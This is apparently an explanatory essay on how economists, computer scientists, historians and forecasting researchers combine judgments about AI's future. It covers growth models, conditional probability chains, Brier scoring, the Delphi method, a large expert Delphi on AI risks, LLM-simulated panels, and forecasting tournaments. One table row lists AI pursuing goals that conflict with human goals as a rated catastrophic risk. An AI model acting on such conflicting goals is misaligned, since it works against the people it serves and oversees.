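# Combining the judgments of different disciplines about the future of AI

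## Why forecasts about AI draw on several disciplines

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect economies, governments and human safety. No academic discipline covers all of this. Computer scientists measure what the systems can do. Economists study how new technologies spread and affect output and wages, while scholars of security and law study how states react to them. Another group, mostly psychologists and statisticians, studies who predicts well, on which topics, and how far ahead. These groups often give very different answers to the same question, and they have no agreed method for combining their answers.

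*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, compares several scenarios for economic growth. At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible by the end of this decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects only a modest boost. Output doubles in about 34 years at 2.07% a year, which the paper takes as the historical trend for the world economy, but in under three years at 30%.

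Some of that gap is only apparent, because people are answering different questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that any forecast of those effects combines a view about how capable AI will become with a view about how the economy will adopt it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, separates three stages: the first system with a given capability, its deployment in ordinary products and work, and measurable change in society. Computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the last. So a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

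### One question followed through four fields

Real disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same precise question. One such question is whether world output, in some year before 2050, will exceed its highest earlier level by 30%. Using the highest earlier level means that a rebound from a crash doesn't count. The threshold comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They call such growth "explosive" and give it about even odds of happening by the end of the century, a later deadline than 2050.

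Their argument begins with computing. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, and divide it by what a dollar of AI hardware delivered at 2023 prices. The result is about $15,000 for each digital worker. They then put that cost into a simple growth model, in which growth passes 30% a year if

cost per digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

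where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At $15,000 the required share is about 20%, which Western countries have managed before. But the brain may need ten times as much computation, and then the required share is 100%, which no economy could manage. The economist's answer therefore hangs on a dispute about brains and chips that economists can't settle. Time matters too: if hardware prices keep halving every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, the factor of ten disappears in a little over eight years.

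A second model by Erdil and Besiroglu estimates how much output would rise if AI could cheaply do all but a fraction f of the economy's tasks. Output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how strongly the remaining human tasks limit total output. If ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold when f is 10% and sixteenfold when f is 25%. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have no good information about f. The formula also assumes practically unlimited AI labour on every automated task, but they estimate that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million digital workers at most.

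For growth to average 30% a year, a hundredfold rise would also have to be complete within about 18 years. Spread over a century, it amounts to less than 5% a year. How quickly the rise could happen is a question for people who study investment and adoption. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. It isn't clear how much ChatGPT's rapid uptake should count against the factory evidence, since opening an account is much easier than reorganising a factory.

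Governments could restrict the training of the largest AI systems for a while, because it takes huge amounts of computing hardware, which is hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu still think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They compare it with nuclear arms control, where states coordinate but have not stopped proliferation, because the military advantage is too attractive. They also cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers carried out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans. These comparisons are sensible, but they are claims about politics and history from two researchers who study trends in AI, and a specialist in arms control might well choose different ones.

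### A chain of probabilities

A probability forecast assigns a probability between 0% and 100% to an event that has a date and a clear test of whether it happened. A conditional forecast does the same on the assumption that some other event does or does not happen. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, so in principle each field can estimate one of the probabilities to be multiplied.

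The figures below are invented. Four people each give a figure for every step in the chain, and the bold figure in each column is the one in that person's own field.

| Link (each assumes the links above it) | Computer scientist | Labour economist | Historian of technology | Security scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most human work by 2040 | **50%** | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| It does so more cheaply than people across most of the economy | 90% | **60%** | 50% | 60% |
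| Firms are willing and able to install it fast enough for 30% growth before 2050 | 80% | 50% | **30%** | 50% |
| Governments do not stop them | 90% | 80% | 80% | **70%** |
| Whole chain | 32% | 7% | 2% | 8% |

If everyone defers to the specialist on each link, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 6%. The computer scientist's own estimate is five times as high. Her figure is already used for the link she knows best, so the whole difference comes from links where someone else is the expert.

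She doesn't necessarily have to defer to him. She may suspect that the historian's 30% describes electric motors, and that AI able to do most human work would help to install itself. If so, he has answered a different conditional question from the one in the table, and his expertise applies less directly than the multiplication implies. The chain also covers only one route to explosive growth, so a full answer would add the probability of the other routes. Every extra link lowers the product, so someone who cautiously sets each figure a little too low ends up with an overall estimate that is far too low.

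Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 were, and how fast the American economy would grow in each case. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% if progress was rapid and 2.5% when no pace of progress was specified. Because the survey asked about progress and growth separately, readers can see whether two people disagree about the technology or about the economy.

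### Four things that integration can mean

People who want the disciplines to "integrate" their forecasts may have quite different results in mind, and the invented table helps to separate them.

One way to combine the judgments is aggregation, in which a rule merges separate estimates into a single number and nobody has to change their mind. The mean of the four overall answers is about 13% and the median about 8%. The result depends on the rule. If each of the same four people supplies only one link, the combined number is 6%.

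People can also change their minds. Suppose the historian persuades the computer scientist that factories reorganise slowly, and she lowers her estimate for the third link from 80% to 50%. Her overall estimate then falls from 32% to 20%, closer to his. This movement of people's own estimates towards each other is called convergence. It can happen because someone learned something or because someone got tired of arguing, and the final numbers look the same either way.

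A third approach is to build one joined model in which each field's output becomes the next field's input, as climate researchers do when they link emissions, temperature and economic damage. A joined model can include feedback loops, which are lost when four percentages are simply multiplied. For example, economic growth can fund more chips, which speed up AI research, and better AI then raises growth again.

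The last approach is to coordinate action without a shared view. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should set triggers in advance. For example, planners would revisit their long timelines once AI systems automate more than half of AI research. The computer scientist who estimates 32% and the historian who estimates 2% could both support that today without changing their estimates or combining them.

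### Base rates and mechanisms

One source for the individual figures is a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases. Most of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed forecast growth near its recent trend. Their reasons included historical base rates, slow adoption and an ageing population.

Even a solid base rate can be misapplied over long periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People may mistakenly average the yearly figures to get 1% or add them to get 100%.

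The alternative is to reason from a mechanism. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an economy can use its output to build more machines but cannot directly use it to make more people. If AI can replace workers, the economy can build digital workers too, and growth accelerates as long as returns do not diminish too fast. In their model, this happens when λ/φ + β > 1. Here β measures how strongly output responds to capital, which now includes digital workers, and λ/φ measures how well research effort turns into new ideas, given that ideas get harder to find. They take λ/φ to be about 0.32 from a study of the American economy, so β has to exceed 0.68. This means that doubling the stock of machines and digital workers must raise output by at least 60%, which is not a demanding assumption.

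Both approaches are less reliable than they look. The base rate depends on which period is used as the reference class. World growth has stayed far below 30% in recent decades, but the Industrial Revolution raised growth roughly tenfold, so a longer history contains at least one jump of the size being forecast. The mechanism depends on a model that economists have tested only in economies where people do the work, and Erdil and Besiroglu say explicitly that they are extrapolating beyond that range. People who accept all these facts can still disagree about the forecast because they differ in how much they trust the historical record relative to the model.

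### Why nobody can score the long-run answers yet

For short-run questions there is a good way to settle such disputes, which is to keep score. The usual measure is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. If the event happens:

- a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- a forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

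Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the errors also rewards honesty. A person who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

A Brier score means little unless it is compared with other scores on the same questions. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes that people who forecast sport or the weather may score better than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their questions are easier. The foundation wanted to know how far to trust its own ten-year forecasts, but its essay found very little to learn from old ones. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access", which could mean thousands of users or billions. Others were precise, but the data needed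 to check them was missing or contradictory. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and often nobody had planned to check the results.

Better studies are possible but slow. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked experts for forecasts about nuclear proliferation and national borders up to 25 years ahead, the last of which could not be scored until 2022. Some participants also made forecasts about nuclear war over 100 years, which cannot be fully scored until 2097. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders. The researchers warn that their samples were small and their measure of expertise was crude. They also deliberately chose topics that change slowly, so the result is a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months. Still, it counts against any blanket rule for or against specialists.

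A forecast about AI in the year 2100 may not be testable for decades, and if a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. The obvious substitute is a forecaster's record on short-run questions, but nobody has shown that skill at predicting next year's events carries over to unprecedented ones. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to proven forecasters. The weighting matters because the two groups differ widely on the risk of extinction from AI.

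Splitting a question into a series of smaller ones makes forecasts somewhat easier to check, because the early questions resolve first. Forecasters can check their predictions of chip prices and adoption rates every year. But accuracy about chip prices is little evidence of accuracy about whether governments will intervene, and a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true.

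### Six views on what to do instead

Researchers therefore argue about procedure: how should people from different fields work together while the outcome is still unknown? There are six main views.

Supporters of the Delphi method question a panel repeatedly and anonymously, and show its members the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Others favour teams that mix domain experts with superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-run questions. Tetlock and colleagues are among those who recommend adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree jointly choose tests or questions that bear on their dispute. Modellers want each field to contribute its own part to one connected model, whether of the whole economy or of a particular risk. Some prefer standing panels, whose experts work together for years and may publish reports that all members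 accept. A final camp has abandoned the aim of a common forecast and asks only that the groups share data, measures or plans while each keeps its own theory of where AI is going.

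## The case for anonymous rounds of expert judgment

Governments plan decades ahead, and their plans depend on guesses about the future. Gordon and Helmer (1964) started from this fact in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. No tested theory could predict how technology would develop over the next fifty years, so planners would keep relying on intuition. Gordon and Helmer argued that planners should at least collect it systematically, from people who knew the subject.

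Both men worked for RAND, an American research organisation, where Helmer and Norman Dalkey had developed the Delphi method to replace meetings. Each expert fills in the questionnaires alone and, before each new round, sees the panel's answers and reasons without names.

Anonymous rounds are meant to avoid problems that arise in meetings. A fluent or senior person can win people over with a bad argument. People who have stated a view in public don't like to abandon it, and others drift towards whatever the majority seems to think. If nobody knows who wrote what, rank counts for much less and people can change their minds without losing face. An economist who would hesitate to contradict a famous computer scientist in person can do so anonymously, and the computer scientist has to deal with the argument without knowing who made it. Exchanging reasons also helps, because an expert may have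 overlooked something that a colleague in another field considers obvious.

Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the resulting forecasts were reliable. They said that the obvious objections, such as ambiguous questions and the difficulty of judging expertise, generally apply even more strongly to less systematic ways of using intuition. But Delphi hides only the panelists' names, so they can still see where the majority stands and follow it.

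### Four questionnaires, round by round

Between June 1963 and January 1964, Gordon and Helmer ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel replied.

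In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. They trimmed the replies to 49 inventions. In the second round, each expert estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in each of a series of time periods, and the organisers calculated the year by which that expert gave it a 50% chance of existing. They judged that the panel already roughly agreed on ten items. One was reliable weather forecasts, for which the median answer was 1975 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

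In the third round, they told the panel about these ten agreements and invited objections. They also picked 17 of the other 39 items to ask about again, reworded some of them, and asked panelists who had given unusual dates to explain them. In the fourth round, they shared the minority's reasons with the panel. The table tracks two of the items, giving the median year with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

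| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread, accepted use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The range for gene modification shrank from 51 years to 20, and the range for personality drugs from 66 years to 20. Supporters of Delphi hope for this kind of narrowing, but it is hard to tell what caused it, because Gordon and Helmer had reworded the questions and the panel's membership had changed. They could only conjecture that clearer questions had narrowed the ranges, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians.

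The item on drugs is particularly odd. Before the last round, the panel read the minority's reasons for expecting a long delay, which were that research had barely begun and that a hostile public would slow progress. The median then moved 17 years earlier, away from the minority. Perhaps the others found those reasons weak, or perhaps the minority gave up.

Events outside the panel can also change the answers. None of the people who answered both the first and last questionnaires on war raised their estimate of the chance of a major war within ten years, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original figure. Gordon and Helmer thought events in the seven months between the questionnaires had made people more hopeful.

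### What the 1964 panels expected from automation

The automation panel dated 25 developments, and Gordon and Helmer listed them in order of the median date. The panel got some of this order right and some of it wrong. Direct links between shops and banks for checking credit came third, which was a good guess. The automation of office work and services, on a scale that would displace a quarter of the workforce, came fifth, ahead of computers that could look up legal information or translate with correct grammar. Computers were searching legal texts by the 1970s, while offices have automated a great deal since then without putting close to a quarter of all workers out of a job. (The item doesn't specify whether people who moved to other work would count as displaced.) The panel also put self-steering cars ahead of newspapers sent electronically and printed at home.

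The science panel was too optimistic about translation. It listed automated translators before reliable weather forecasts, so its median date for translators was no later than 1975. Good machine translation arrived decades later.

Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought countermeasures would prevent the worst. The panel rated ten such measures for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. New kinds of employment and retraining came near the top on all three, and laws protecting household and service jobs from automation came last on all three. The three ratings may have been similar because governments tend to adopt measures that work, but the experts' hopes may also have influenced their forecasts.

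RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) looks back on the study and concludes that many of the predictions came true, including those of artificial organs and oral contraceptives. A fair test would instead compare each event with its predicted date and count the misses as well as the hits. The vague wording of some items makes that difficult. For example, the science panel's list includes a central data store with "wide access", an item that Open Philanthropy found impossible to judge.

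The 1964 study also combined different fields less than its range of topics suggests, because each panel worked on its own subject. The population panel expected growth to level off without famine. The science panel expected synthetic protein within about 40 years and large-scale ocean farming early in the next century, but the automation panel doubted that an effective worldwide system for distributing food would exist until later in the twenty-first century. Gordon and Helmer compared these forecasts themselves, and wondered whether the population panel would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two. They had sent every participant copies of all six questionnaires, but never asked the panels to reconcile their answers.

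### Sackman's attack and the experimental record

Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, attacked the method in *Delphi Critique* (1975). He treated anonymity as a weakness because, although it protects experts from pressure by colleagues, it also leaves them unaccountable for careless answers and prevents anyone from cross-examining them. He also distrusted the agreement Delphi produces, since people who see the group's median may move towards it without learning anything. He advised organisations to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

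The 1964 study gives him some support. Gordon and Helmer used their own judgment to decide when a panel agreed closely enough and which disputed items deserved another round. Different organisers could have reported a different consensus from the same answers.

Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments was more favorable to Delphi than Sackman was. It found that Delphi groups tended to be more accurate than ordinary meetings and simple averages of separate estimates, but not consistently more accurate than other structured procedures. Many of the experiments used students and questions whose answers the researchers already knew. They are decent evidence that Delphi can improve estimates of facts, but much weaker evidence about 50-year forecasts. A later section covers experiments on social influence, which bear more directly on Sackman's worry about the pull of the median.

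### The 272-expert study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of the method on AI, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which is a good rate for such a long questionnaire.

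Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. Candidates needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive pieces of work on AI risk or governance. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people invited through the database and by colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Among participants who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Nearly half of those who named a type of employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at companies developing the most advanced AI.

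The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two of the paper's 188 authors list the bank as their employer, and many of the 188 were also on the panel. The recruitment concerns me more than the funding, because people who have chosen to work on the harms of AI, and then volunteer for a survey about them, are probably more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this.

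The experts judged 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses, and "severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or $10 billion. Harm became "catastrophic" above a million deaths or from $100 billion in losses, or with an intangible disaster such as the global collapse of democracy. To see how the scoring works, take an invented expert who gives the five levels 5, 15, 35, 30 and 15 points, from negligible to catastrophic. Her chance of catastrophe is 15%, and her mean severity is

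0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.35.

Each expert did this for two scenarios. In one, companies and governments add no further measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 for five of the risks.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Existing practices continue | Pragmatic mitigations |
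|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Under existing practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigation, five stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the top three risks in the table. All 24 stayed above 5%.

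These percentages can't simply be added up, because one disaster could belong to several categories. An attack with a biological weapon made with AI's help, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The benefit of mitigation is also uncertain, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the "pragmatic" efforts undefined. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law, in which case their forecasts were based on different assumptions.

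The ranking also depends on the measure. Dangerous capabilities, competition, and weapons and cyberattacks all have a mean severity of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. The mean gives equal weight to the step from negligible to minor and the step from severe to catastrophic, although the first can add a few thousand dollars in losses and the second $90 billion.

### Where the experts agreed

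The experts also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of the answers lying within one point of the median and more than 60% matching it exactly (their supplement gives this second figure as 50%). The panel often reached consensus by this definition. It rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as the most responsible.

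Agreement was much more common at the extremes. Of the combinations of group and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this contrast may come from the rule itself. A median of 5 means that at least half of the panel answered 5, which almost meets the requirement for exact matches, while a median of 3 gives no such guarantee. But the 90% requirement is harder to meet at the top of the scale, because only two possible answers lie within one point of 5, compared with three for a median of 3.

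Saeri and colleagues did not apply the rule to the probabilities of catastrophe. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is an average, and the experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The figure aggregates their judgments but does not show convergence.

Saeri and colleagues report the experts' final answers but not how the spread changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the experts moved closer together. Such a change would also be hard to interpret. To save time, the researchers filled in each person's earlier answers in the later rounds, so anyone who skipped a question kept their old estimate. If the spread barely changed, the experts could have firmly disagreed or just been too tired to revise their answers.

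### How much the study combined different fields

Because experts rated severity only within their own areas, each average comes from a different subset of the panel. The number of people claiming expertise ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Averaging this way is like using only the bold figures in the previous section's invented table. It uses specialised knowledge well, but specialists may be unusually worried about the problem they chose to study, and there are no ratings from outside the area to compare with theirs. The published breakdown of the panel gives region, employer, gender and area of risk expertise, but not academic discipline, so it can't show whether economists and computer scientists disagreed about the same risk.

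For one question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. The top choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. If each expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so experts chose the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict. The experts' concerns also differed from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity.

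The written comments help to explain why more rounds might not have closed these gaps. One expert read the others' remarks on AI that performs worse for some groups of people and noticed that they were measuring harm in different ways. For example, if a formula overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants, the harm could include all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what the likely alternative would cause. Gordon and Helmer reworded questions when comments exposed a problem like this, but in other cases better wording would not be enough. Saeri and colleagues observe that disagreement about vulnerability is largely about facts, whereas disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. More evidence about who is exposed to a risk won't determine whether a company that rents out computing hardware should be held responsible for what its customers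 do.

Even the factual disputes may persist after experts have a good discussion of their reasons. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not.

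The definition of "catastrophic" also makes these results hard to combine with other forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest described in the next section, the threshold was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, at least sixty times lower than their own figure for dangerous capabilities. Much of that gap must come from the threshold, since a loss of $100 billion is far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. Some of it may come from differences between the forecasters, because domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than generalists do. Measuring that effect would require a question that both groups have answered.

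### Panels of simulated experts

Recruiting hundreds of people for three rounds is slow, and some researchers have tried to replace them with language models. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as both the experts and the organiser. They gave each simulated expert a randomly chosen nationality, education and field of experience. The organiser turned the experts' replies into ratings questions, then used the average ratings to write new open questions. The process ran for five rounds, and they repeated the whole exercise three times. This produced themes such as geopolitical tension, regulation and economic inequality.

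Bertolotti and Mari point out that simulated experts don't get tired or drop out. They also assume that the bandwagon effect is negligible because the simulated experts don't differ in strength of personality, but a language model given a summary of the majority view could easily adopt it. Repeating the exercise with the same model shows whether the results are stable, but the model can make the same mistake each time.

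*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated panel against real events. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and it may depend on a forecast, such as whether a company's executives would really take a dangerous system offline within a day. Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 50 experts in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The experts estimated a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers, and estimated again, for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final forecast gave more weight to experts whose answers had varied less between rounds.

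Barrett and colleagues tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus that had opened after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the people on Metaculus, and they report that it was better calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. Calibration is only part of accuracy. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability can be well calibrated if that probability matches how often the events happen overall, but the forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The weighting is also questionable, because a simulated expert may keep the same answer even when there is good reason to change it.

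Disagreement within the simulated panel may still be a useful warning of error. The estimates tended to vary more on questions that the panel got wrong, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.053).

Fifty simulated experts do not provide fifty independent opinions. If the errors of N forecasters are equally large and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

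N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 50 forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about 4.6. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.2. Neither study measured this correlation, but it is likely to be high when every expert is the same model with the same training data and a different job title. Barrett and colleagues made the answers more varied by increasing the randomness of the model's output, but random variation adds no knowledge. Human experts have correlated errors as well, particularly once they have read the same feedback, which is a good reason to keep the first-round answers.

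### Language models as assistants

Other researchers keep the human panel and use the model as an assistant. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts AI-written summaries of the panel's comments, along with the comments themselves. Including the original comments is a sensible precaution, because a summary influences which arguments the panel notices.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, went further and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the same questions as the experts. The questions were about medicine and physical training, which have a large literature. Gemini matched 95% of the conclusions in six published statements of expert consensus. Speed and Metwally let it consult only evidence from before each statement, but its training data may still have included the conclusions.

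They then ran new studies with panels of six senior experts. In one, on strength training and mixed exercise, Gemini disagreed with the experts on four of 159 items, and all four required judgment about a particular situation that went beyond the published evidence. Questions about the future of AI require that kind of judgment far more often, so a model trained on the literature is probably more useful for preparing the questionnaire than for answering it.

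## The case for mixing specialists with generalist forecasters

Delphi organisers choose panel members for their knowledge of the subject and seldom check how well they estimate probabilities. The experts Saeri and colleagues questioned gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but nobody has a record of how often events happen when such experts call them 20% likely.

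The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers treat estimating probabilities as a separate skill that researchers can measure and people can practise. Specialists know the mechanisms, such as how a weapons programme gets its fuel or why an AI model fails a test. Superforecasters are good at finding base rates and are well calibrated on short-run questions. On this view, a team with both kinds of people should forecast better than a team with only one kind.

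Suppose a generalist and a specialist are estimating the chance that a government will fall within a year (the numbers are invented). Governments in similar countries fall in 5% of years, so the generalist starts with odds of 1 to 19. The specialist reports that the finance minister has just resigned, and that such resignations are four times as common before a collapse as at other times. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 19, or about 17%. Alone, the generalist would have missed the resignation and stayed at 5%, while the specialist, who can picture the collapse vividly, might have said 50%.

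### Selection, training and teamwork in the Good Judgment Project

Most of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Tetlock and Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the volunteers were 40 on average, 83% were men, and 74% were American citizens.

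Mellers and colleagues attribute the project's accuracy to training, teamwork and the selection of the best performers. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for common biases. In randomised trials, an hour or less of training improved Brier scores by roughly 6% to 11%. Teams let people share information and question each other's reasons. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

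Each year the project also picked out the top 2% of its volunteers, named them superforecasters and put them on teams together for the following year. According to the book, they then became about 50% more accurate, whereas their scores would have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. The gain came from talent, better colleagues and stronger motivation, so *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

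Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, also credit the way the project aggregated its forecasts. After averaging, the researchers pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. One common formula replaces an average p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is greater than 1. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that each person holds only part of the evidence and is cautious for that reason, so an average of cautious people is too cautious. The same formula turns 3% into 0.1%, which makes it a dangerous habit to carry over to rare disasters.

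The project's success is limited evidence about forecasting AI because, according to AI Impacts, its questions were about geopolitical events between a few months and a year ahead. One question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012. The researchers didn't set out to pair superforecasters with specialists, so mixing the two is a plausible extension of their results that they did not test.

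Good scores on such questions are also weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% gets 0.00001. The first forecast is about eight times the second, but the difference between their scores is too small to notice in a forecaster's average. Even with 100 independent events that each had a 3% chance, there would be a 5% chance that none of them happened.

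### How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger run with Josh Rosenberg, tried to adapt the format in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held online from June to October 2022.

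The tournament described in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) had 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk and a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, for example on the cost of training the largest AI system. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as "extinction".

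The forecasters went through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and both could revise their answers.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for revised forecasts.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

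The organisers asked for written reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and collected more than five million words. Clancy (2023) reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on the short-run questions, with bonuses to be paid in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. They also rewarded persuasion, giving cash prizes to the team members whose comments and explanations their teams voted most useful.

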